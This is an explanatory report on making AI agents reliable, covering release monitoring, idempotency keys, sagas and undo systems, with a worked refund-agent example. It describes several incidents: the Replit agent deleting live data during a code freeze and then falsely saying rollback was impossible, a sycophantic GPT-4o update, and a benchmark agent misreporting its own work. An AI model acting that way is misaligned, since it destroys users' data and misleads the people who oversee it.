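Waiting is sometimes better than switching to a backup model. Suppose the main model is down for six hours, and the backup wrongly pays 6% of claims instead of the usual 3%. On 6,000 claims, the shop would make 360 wrong payments, costing $14,400. If it held the claims until the main model returned, customers would get their money six hours later. Most could probably wait, but a hospital or an emergency line might have to accept the weaker model, perhaps with narrower permissions.

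### The case for diversity, and its costs

Using different models helps when the alternatives are good enough. Chen found that a mixture of different models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were similar in quality. But each additional model costs money to run and needs its own instructions, tests and monitoring. A weak model also adds errors.

A second model may be more useful for flagging doubtful decisions than for voting. Suppose two models each err on 5% of claims and share half of their errors. They would disagree on about 48 of 1,000 claims an hour, and the shop could send these to its staff. If the staff decided them correctly, about 26 wrong decisions would remain, roughly as many as with three voters. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues needed 33 seconds per decision, and at that rate the 48 claims would take one person less than half an hour.

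Adding a person may also provide more independence than adding another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

When software can check a rule, the shop can use a simple program instead of another model. A program that compares two dates can't misread the policy or accept a forged courier notice. But if the program and the agent both get the purchase date from the same order lookup, one wrong date would cause both to make errors. The program should instead take the date from the payment service's record of the sale.

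## Releasing changes in stages and noticing silent decline

If the shop moves its eight cells to a new model one at a time, a bad version reaches only some customers at first. That helps only if someone notices the problem before the last cell switches. A crash is obvious within minutes, but the dashboard looks the same if the share of claims paid wrongly rises from 1% to 2%.

### What counts as a change

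Changes to an AI system include more than new code. Pan and colleagues list prompts, policies, models, tools, skills and workflows, and warn that changes to the documents a system retrieves can pass directly into its output.

| Change | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version |
| Instructions | A new line asks for shorter replies |
| Tool description | Someone rewrites the text that tells the model what the order lookup returns |
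| Retrieved data | Staff add a holiday returns policy to the documents the agent searches |
| Serving software | The supplier changes how its servers share out requests |
| Settings | The model's reasoning effort drops from high to medium |

Some of these changes look too small to test. Murphy and Underwood want a model's version number to cover its training data, filters and hidden instructions, and even design changes that should make no difference but occasionally do. The shop could give one version number to the whole combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, and release or withdraw it as a unit. Otherwise, going back to the old model might leave it running with instructions written for the new one, a combination nobody has tested.

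### From offline tests to full release

A change usually starts with offline tests, in which the shop runs the new version on past claims for which staff already know the right outcome. These tests are cheap to run and harm nobody, but they can't include products or tricks that appear later.

The next stage is shadow running. The new version receives a copy of every live claim, and the harness records its decisions without carrying them out. Staff can compare both versions on identical claims and review only the disagreements. The shop pays for two models meanwhile, and it has to replace the new version's payment tool with a dummy. Shadow running is less informative for long conversations, because the customer replies to the old version's messages, not the new one's.

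In a canary release, the new version makes real decisions for a small share of customers. The shop should choose these customers at random and keep each customer on one version, so that someone with three claims doesn't have them decided by different versions. If the results are good, the shop increases the share in steps until everyone has the new version.

Murphy and Underwood see two difficulties with canaries for AI models. Model behaviour depends on what users do, which changes over time, so a canary may have to run long enough to delay releases. Companies often run several models at once, and these can influence each other, leaving no stable baseline for comparison.

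### How long a canary takes

Suppose the old version wrongly pays 1% of claims, and the shop wants to know whether the new one wrongly pays 2%. For two groups of equal size, the number of requests needed in each is about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 2,300 requests in each group.

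At 5% of traffic, the canary handles 50 refunds an hour and needs 46 hours. Over that time, a version with a 2% failure rate makes 23 more wrong payments than the old one would have made. They cost at most $4,600, if every one is at the $200 cap, and about $920 at the average amount. A much worse version could lose more, but it would also show itself sooner:

| New version's failure rate | Requests in each group | Time at 5% of traffic |
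|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2 hours |
| 2% | 2,300 | 46 hours |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 6 days |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 4½ months |

A canary is therefore good at finding large faults but almost useless for finding small ones. Shadow running is faster because the new version can process all 1,000 claims an hour, reaching 2,300 in under two and a half hours.

Staff still have to decide which refunds were wrong, which takes about 150 hours for both canary groups at two minutes per refund. The old version handles its 2,300 refunds in under three hours, but the shop should sample them from the whole 46 hours so that a quiet night or a busy Saturday affects both groups equally.

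The formula also assumes that the shop checks the result only once, at the end. If someone checks every hour and withdraws the new version at the first apparently significant difference, the shop will reject good versions much more than 5% of the time.

### Detecting a decline as it happens

After full release there is no end date, so the shop needs a test it can apply continuously. Sequential change detection provides one. In a standard version called CUSUM (cumulative sum), the shop keeps a running score S and updates it after each refund that staff check:

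*new S = max(0, old S + x)*

Here x is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 2% failure rate than at 1%. A wrong refund adds ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.69, and a correct one subtracts about 0.01, so about 68 correct refunds cancel a wrong one. At a 1% failure rate there are 99 correct refunds for each wrong one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 2% there are only 49, so the score climbs until it crosses the alarm threshold.

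The choice of threshold is a trade between false alarms and delay. If staff check a random 100 refunds an hour, the averages are roughly:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 2% | Extra loss during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 days | 6 hours | $2,400 |
| 5 | 24 days | 11 hours | $4,400 |
| 7 | 6 months | 16 hours | $6,400 |

Raising the threshold sharply reduces false alarms and lengthens the detection delay only gradually. The shop can probably tolerate one false alarm a month, but people who get one every three days may start ignoring them. Pan and colleagues likewise advise choosing a method based on how harmful false alarms and late detection would be.

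The figures assume independent errors, so a burst of similar claims from one customer could set off an alarm even if the agent hasn't changed. Checking 100 refunds an hour would also occupy three or four people around the clock. Tracking how often staff overrule the agent on the claims they already review would take less work, though those claims are not a random sample.

### The GPT-4o update

Statistics don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

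The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable test results and the impressions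 of a few testers, and it released the update.

By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

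A longer A/B test would probably have made things worse. The test measured whether users liked the responses, and people often like flattery, so more data would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged a canary by customer ratings, since customers would give excellent ratings to an agent that pays every claim. The experts' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on whether users liked the responses.

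OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good, and that it will test for sycophancy. It also plans to offer some updates first to volunteers who give feedback. Giving testers' impressions this much weight will sometimes hold back a good update, but that seems acceptable with so many users. A slower release would have helped too, because the update went from a small test group to everyone in about a day, and monitoring revealed the problem only over the next two days.

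### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software that served the model. They caused a decline in quality in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared work misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. The fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

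The second fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. A model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time, and the misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. For example, someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was harder to find. A model picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to identify them across many chips. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until late August, when engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail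 on the next. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the second and third faults affected overall.

The company's benchmarks, spot checks and canaries missed all three. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty server could make answers worse without changing many test scores.

A fault that affects only a small share of requests is also hard to detect in the average failure rate. Suppose a model normally fails on 5% of tasks, but misrouted requests fail 20% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to only 5.12%, and detecting the change takes about 520,000 requests in each group. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 7.4%, and about 1,600 requests in each group are enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 70 requests from each. Operators should therefore measure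 quality separately for each type of server, although more comparisons mean more false alarms.

Users began complaining in early August, but the first reports looked like ordinary variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read conversations with Claude, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic kept these limits and promised better tools for investigating the conversations that users report. It also switched to an exact method of choosing tokens and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

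### The 2026 decline in Claude Code

A similar problem followed within months, this time mostly in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
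- On 26 March, it began deleting a session's older reasoning once the user had been away for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. It removed this on 20 April.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The length limit passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. If the score fell from 70% to 67% of tasks, reliably detecting the drop with independent runs would take about 3,800 tasks per version.

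Anthropic now runs broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also promises a gradual release and a waiting period for any change that might reduce quality. These steps are sensible, but the company had already promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 faults, and its evaluations still missed the newer faults.

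LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for silently degrading Claude Code for about seven weeks and argues that developers need information during an incident, not weeks later. Anthropic did announce the first of the three changes inside the program, but the criticism is fair for the other two, since users could not tell a fault in the product from their own mistakes.

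Detection in each of these cases relied heavily on users' complaints. Google has tried to make this more systematic with Detectr, which uses AI to filter and group complaints from social media, support requests and forums. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Detectr was the main way Google's staff learned of many outages and that it has cut the outages' effect on customers by hundreds of hours in total. The shop could use a similar system to find valid claims that its agent refuses. The system would reveal little about invalid claims that the agent pays, because customers have little reason to complain about undeserved refunds.

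### Hardware that computes wrong answers

Even if nobody changes anything, a processor can start making arithmetic errors without crashing or reporting a fault. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random memory errors that engineers used to worry about.

The most detailed recent figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored the training of language models over 35 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of processor that does most AI work). They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

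Their system, AEGIS, first runs a quick check on selected calculations. When a GPU multiplies two tables of numbers, for example, AEGIS compares the row totals of the result with totals it calculates separately, which takes much less work than the multiplication. If they don't match closely enough, AEGIS repeats the suspicious calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. The checks and repeated calculations slowed training by only 0.86%.

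Of eight machines known to be faulty, AEGIS found all eight, while the manufacturer's tests, which take hours, found two. This comparison is biased against the manufacturer's tests, because ByteDance had already removed the machines that failed earlier stress tests. But *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second study of ByteDance's hardware, examined 23 defective GPUs and reports that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Many faults appear only with particular data, so the best test was to repeat the exact work that had gone wrong. About 40% of the faults appeared roughly a year after installation, so testing new hardware is not enough.

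Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the corruption they saw, because error-correcting circuits protect it. However, Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in memory that error correction had missed.

Both studies concern training, so their rates may not apply to a model that answers customers. Meta warns that corruption in such a model can affect thousands of users and get around privacy or integrity rules. It tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and alongside normal work it runs very short tests that cover the fleet in days. The shop can't test its supplier's processors, but a separate program that checks dates and amounts would block many of the bad payments that faulty processors might cause.

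### Rolling back when code changes quickly

The usual remedy for a bad release is to roll back to the previous version. This becomes harder as AI writes more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues discuss a four- to tenfold increase in code volume. At that volume, by the time engineers find a fault, others may have added dozens of changes. Rolling back removes those too, including any security fixes. Google calls this the intervening pull request problem (a pull request is a proposed change to shared code).

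Suppose the shop makes five changes a day, 2% of changes fix security flaws, and a faulty change takes two days to discover. Rolling it back also removes nine other changes, and there is a 17% chance that at least one of them is a security fix. At four times the pace, a rollback removes 39 other changes and the chance rises to 55%. At ten times the pace, it is 86%.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose three remedies. Feature flags are settings that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running. Adaptive rollouts use automated checks of the live service, instead of a fixed waiting period, to decide how fast a release should spread. With generated fixes, AI writes and releases a small patch for the fault, so nobody has to undo other work. They present all three as plans and report no results.

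Companies are under pressure to release security fixes faster. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that AI tools are finding flaws more quickly and cheaply, so more emergency patches are needed. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Waiting leaves customers exposed, but experts warn that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

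An outage at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025 is a useful test of both positions. The company was rushing to protect its customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the fix caused an error in an internal testing tool, so engineers turned the tool off with a switch that acted on the whole network at once, which triggered the outage. Cloudflare (2025) says the failures lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of its web traffic. Like Cloudflare's outage of 18 November, this one followed a change that went to the whole network.

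The patch was urgent, but the tool was internal, so turning it off could probably have waited for a staged release. The case also weakens the argument for feature flags as a safe alternative to rollback. Turning off a flag runs code that engineers may rarely have tested, and the change can reach every server in seconds. Teams should test turning each flag off before they need to do it and, unless serious harm is already under way, start with a few servers.

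Generated fixes have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers introduced the third fault of 2025 while repairing an earlier one, and an AI model could make the same mistake. AI may also help to catch such errors. When Anthropic later gave two models the code change behind the 2026 memory bug and the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, but this was only one bug, and engineers already knew about it. Google wants separate agents to write and test code, which should help, although two agents built on the same model may overlook the same flaw.

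Adaptive rollouts look like the most useful of the three proposals, because they can match the waiting period to the danger. The shop could give an urgent security patch to 5% of customers for two hours, long enough to detect a jump in wrong payments from 1% to 10%. It could then release the patch to everyone and use CUSUM to detect a smaller decline. If attackers were already using the flaw, the shop could start with half its customers and have 100 decisions to check in 12 minutes instead of two hours.

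## Making actions reversible and safe to repeat

Rolling back a release restores the shop's software but doesn't recover its money. The shop needs other ways to reverse its agent's actions and to prevent a restarted job from repeating steps it already completed.

### Erasable, compensable and irreversible effects

How far the shop can reverse a side effect depends mostly on who controls the thing that changed:

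| Side effect | In the refund service | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Erasable | The agent overwrites a note on a customer's record | Restore the earlier note |
| Compensable | The agent cancels an order by mistake | Place the order again and pay for faster delivery |
| Irreversible | The agent emails one customer's address to another | Apologise |

*Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, makes a similar distinction. It can restore local files and settings, but external effects have to be delayed, audited or compensated. An action's category can also change with time. The payment service may be able to cancel a wrong refund in the first few minutes. Later the shop has to ask the customer to return the money, and once a thief has withdrawn it, the loss is probably permanent.

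A delay can make an action easier to reverse. If the payment service holds every refund for an hour, about 1,000 refunds worth $40,000 are waiting at any time, and staff can cancel any of them at no cost. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice the delay. But the hold only helps if someone finds the fault within the hour. The CUSUM test with a threshold of 5 takes about 11 hours to detect a rise in wrong payments from 1% to 2%, so staff could cancel those payments only if the hold lasted at least half a day.

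### Transactions and write-ahead logs

A database can group changes to its own data into a transaction, which it makes either completely or not at all. If the agent has to approve a claim and reduce the customer's monthly refund allowance, a transaction ensures that a crash can't leave only one of the two changes in place.

Many databases use a write-ahead log, recording each intended change in permanent storage before they alter the data. After a crash, the database reads the log, completes every transaction that had become final (committed), and undoes any changes made by the others.

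This works because one system controls all the data. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that a database transaction writes to a single storage engine, which can undo its changes. But the shop's payment service belongs to another company, so the shop cannot use its own log to reverse a payment.

### A crash between paying and recording

Suppose the harness logs that it is about to pay claim 5817, orders a $40 payment, and crashes before recording the result. When it restarts, the log doesn't show whether the payment went through. If the harness tries again, the customer may get $80, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

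The same problem arises without a crash if the payment service's reply gets lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that the action failed. If 1% of replies got lost and the harness always tried again, each hour the shop would pay ten customers twice, at a cost of $400.

An idempotency key prevents a repeated payment order from sending money twice. The key is a label, such as "refund-claim-5817", that the harness attaches to the order. The payment service stores the label with the result. If another order arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result and sends no money.

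| When the harness crashes | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order reaches the payment service | Customer gets $40 | Customer gets $40 |
| After the payment, before recording it | Customer gets $80 | Customer gets $40 |
| After recording the payment | No retry needed | No retry needed |

The payment service has to save the key and the payment in one transaction, or a crash on its side could cause the same problem. If the service doesn't check keys, the shop can't make up for that by keeping better records.

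In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much safe retries depend on the receiving service. They gave two small open models 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money, and dropped the confirmation after each change had taken effect. Without faults, the models succeeded in about 84% of trials. When the harness retried blindly, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. Attaching idempotency keys to every change reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services checked them, though duplicates disappeared on those three. Keeping a local journal of past calls, with no way to query the remote service, still left duplicates in 52% of trials. Commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault in it.

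### Why the model should not invent the key

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the same key. Suppose the model generates a random key, "a81f", when it orders a payment. The reply gets lost, so the harness passes an error to the model, which writes a new order with a new key, "c37d". The payment service receives two orders that look unrelated and pays both.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that when tools accepted idempotency keys, agents attached them in 98% of test runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry. The harness can prevent both errors by creating the key itself and saving it before the first attempt.

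The shop still has to choose which request fields to base the key on. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a method that computes a key from selected fields and returns the stored result if the same key arrives again within 24 hours. If the shop used the order number and the amount, a customer who returned two $40 lamps from one order on the same day would get only one refund. The shop could also refund the same claim twice. If the system crashes after a $40 refund and the model then reassesses the claim at $35, the new amount produces a new key and the customer gets $75.

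A key based on the claim number avoids both problems if each returned lamp has its own claim. The payment service also has to store keys for as long as a retry is possible. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a claim that got stuck on Friday could be paid again on Monday.

Agents can repeat actions even when nothing has failed. In a test from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 payment and awarded 155 loyalty points. When the simulated user pressed it for details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly claimed that it had fabricated the earlier result. It repeated the checkout, which left the customer with 310 points. The agent's messages still gave the right figure, so a grader that read them accepted the response, and only a check of the balance found the duplicate.

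### Sagas and durable execution

Some jobs involve several outside systems. To replace a broken lamp with a cheaper model, the agent might reserve the new lamp, refund the price difference, book a courier and email the customer. No single transaction can cover the warehouse, the payment service and the courier company.

A saga splits such a job into a sequence of steps. Each step commits immediately and has its own compensating action. If the courier booking fails, the harness works backwards, first recovering the price difference and then releasing the lamp. The harness sends the email last because no action can compensate for it.

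*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this pattern to groups of agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), *SagaLLM* generates the compensating actions while planning the job, so someone can check them before they are needed, but their quality depends on how accurately the model represents what each tool does. A compensating action needs its own permissions and can fail. Sagas also leave intermediate steps visible to others, so another customer may be told that the last lamp has gone while the agent is still trying to book a courier.

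With durable execution, the harness saves the result of each step as soon as the step finishes. After a crash, it reruns the job from the beginning but reuses the saved results of completed steps. For an agent, these must include the model's outputs, because the model might produce different ones the second time. If the harness crashes after making a payment but before saving the result, the saved results don't show whether the payment went through, so the steps still need idempotency keys.

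### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a system hides data when someone deletes it and destroys it only after a waiting period. Railway already offered this before an agent deleted PocketOS's database, but not for every method of deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that a deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same command sent by software took effect at once. The agent had sent its command by software. A delay should apply to every method of deletion, and an agent's credentials should not let it shorten the delay.

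Backups also protect against overwritten or corrupted data, which a delay on deletion may not cover. They belong in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access, so that no single command can destroy both the data and its backup.

But restoring a backup can cause new harm. Suppose claims arrive in a mailbox, and the agent pays every valid one that the database doesn't show as paid. Restoring a 12-hour-old backup would erase the records of 12,000 refunds, and the agent could pay them all again, costing $480,000. The hourly cap of $50,000 would only slow the loss. Idempotency keys stored at the payment service would prevent the duplicate payments, as long as the keys hadn't expired.

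### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent more than a week building an app with the coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform. He hadn't realised that development and live data shared one database. SaaStr reports that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change code during a freeze.

The agent deleted the live data anyway, after its database queries returned no results. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the deleted records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, as is any explanation a model gives afterwards.

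The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack (2025) found that Replit's introductory documentation described rollback as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

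SaaStr describes the agent's statement about recovery as deception. The missing documents are a simpler explanation, and none of these accounts shows that the agent had information to the contrary. Either way, SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, so it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known more about AI's false statements. After a loss, people should ask the storage provider or check its documentation to find out whether the data can be recovered, rather than rely on the agent.

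On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken the freeze again. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live data, along with a planning mode in which the agent can't change code. NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised a refund and a postmortem.

Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the live database directly and keeps a removed database for seven days. The agent can still delete a column in the development database, and publishing the app then applies that change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so protection against this route depends on a person reading the warning.

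### From model-written undo to transactional no-regression

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX* that people could check an agent's results afterwards, instead of approving each action, if they could undo the bad actions. Their system has two kinds of undo. In the first, a model writes the reverse command, and for databases and files the system tests it on a small copy. This doesn't guarantee a correct reversal, and details easily go wrong. For example, reversing a sent chat message requires knowing how many messages to delete. The second holds a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a full reversal but may make other users wait. The system couldn't undo emails, so for those it limited the credentials it gave the agent.

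Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, went further with a system of agents that repairs cloud services under a rule called transactional no-regression. The rule depends on a measure of how badly the service is doing:

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

The severity score uses positive weights, and a total outage counts as infinite severity. Before each repair, the system records the state of the service. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity hasn't risen, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest, and returns the service to its earlier state. A series of repairs therefore can't end with higher severity than it began with. In one example, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

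The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each repair has a limited number of commands. To make undo possible, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse and replaces deletions with moves to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for application data and outside systems. The proof also doesn't account for faults that worsen on their own.

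Even when the assumptions hold, customers can suffer while severity is at 30. The rule also doesn't account for any harm the formula leaves out. If an agent cleared the refund service's alerts by emptying the queue of waiting claims, severity would fall and the repair would not be undone.

The team tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks. Using GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the benchmark's own agent. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9% for that benchmark's agent. The team also tested STRATUS without some of its features. With a single attempt per problem, it solved 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. It solved 3 with retries but no undo, and 9 with both retries and undo, which suggests that failed repairs had been making later attempts harder.

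These results come from small benchmarks and an old model. In eight ITBench problems, STRATUS also benefited from a quirk of the simulation, where restarting the failing parts cleared the fault. A lasting misconfiguration would survive a restart. Some operators now use other repair agents on live services, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that every report of this comes from the company that built the agent, and that none has been independently replicated.

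### Holding back what cannot be undone

STRATUS can refuse irreversible commands, but a refund agent has to send money and emails. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays such actions until the rest of the job has succeeded. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. It also waits for any earlier work on the same booking to finish, so that two agents don't act on outdated information.

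These guarantees require every action to pass through Atomix and every label to be correct. If an engineer wrongly labels a bank transfer as reversible, the money leaves immediately. The software that coordinates the agents must also report accurately when earlier work is complete. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no software at this level can prevent that.

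Atomix completed 17 of 30 simulated retail tasks without duplicates or leftover changes when 30% of tool calls had faults. Six alternatives completed at most two each, but a simpler method that restored saved checkpoints completed 16. Atomix's advantage is clearer for irreversible actions. In a separate test, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. The prototype runs as a single process, and its developers don't claim that it prevents duplicates after crashes across several machines.

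Under the stricter condition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task's effects become final only if the result meets the task's requirements. Otherwise the system rolls the effects back or compensates for them. Software can apply this condition only to requirements it can check, such as the refund's amount.

Undoing actions is also harder when several agents change the same data, because reversing one agent's work must not erase another's. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every tool and sub-agent. The shop could then list everything its agents had done for one claim. Few systems support even basic rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on long-running agents and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

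### When undoing fails or does damage

If the agent leaks a password, the shop can change it, but a customer whose home address has leaked can't easily move. A second email can correct a false statement in the first, although the recipient may already have acted on it. If the agent wrongly promises a refund and the customer buys another lamp that evening, cancelling the refund the next morning corrects the shop's accounts but leaves the customer with two lamps to pay for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensating for earlier actions gets harder when the actions of several agents are interleaved.

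Trying to undo an action can be the most damaging step. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that agents can make new wrong changes and deletions during recovery. Idempotency keys don't stop these errors because the errors aren't repeats of earlier operations. The paper also argues that a record of what a failed job changed is evidence of what happened but doesn't give permission to reverse those changes.

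Suppose the shop asks its agent to recover 1,000 suspicious refunds by charging customers' cards. If 5% of those refunds were valid, the agent would take $2,000 from 50 customers who were owed the money. The recovery therefore needs the same protections as the original payments, including a cap and a stable key for each charge. Staff should also check a random sample of these refunds before the agent charges anyone.

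## Why identical requests give different answers

If a customer disputes a refusal and the shop runs the agent again on the same claim to find out what happened, the second run may approve the refund, even though the model, the instructions and the claim are unchanged. One cause is that models usually pick their words partly at random, which the shop can often turn off with a setting. The other is that the servers' arithmetic varies slightly with how busy they are, which only the company that runs them can fix.

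### How a model picks each token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature (T) and converts them into probabilities:

*probability of token i = e^(scoreᵢ / T) / (the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)*

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "approve" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. The model picks "approve" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. Dividing the scores by the temperature never changes which token ranks first, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out. As the temperature approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 100%. Software can't divide by zero, so it simply picks the highest-scoring token when the temperature is set to zero.

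At higher temperatures, the software picks each token with a random number generator. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Two runs with the same seed should therefore pick the same tokens if the token scores are also identical.

In practice, the scores are not always identical. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges of other models' answers and measured how often repeated trials gave different verdicts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to numerical effects on the servers, an explanation that outsiders can't confirm.

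### Why the order of addition matters

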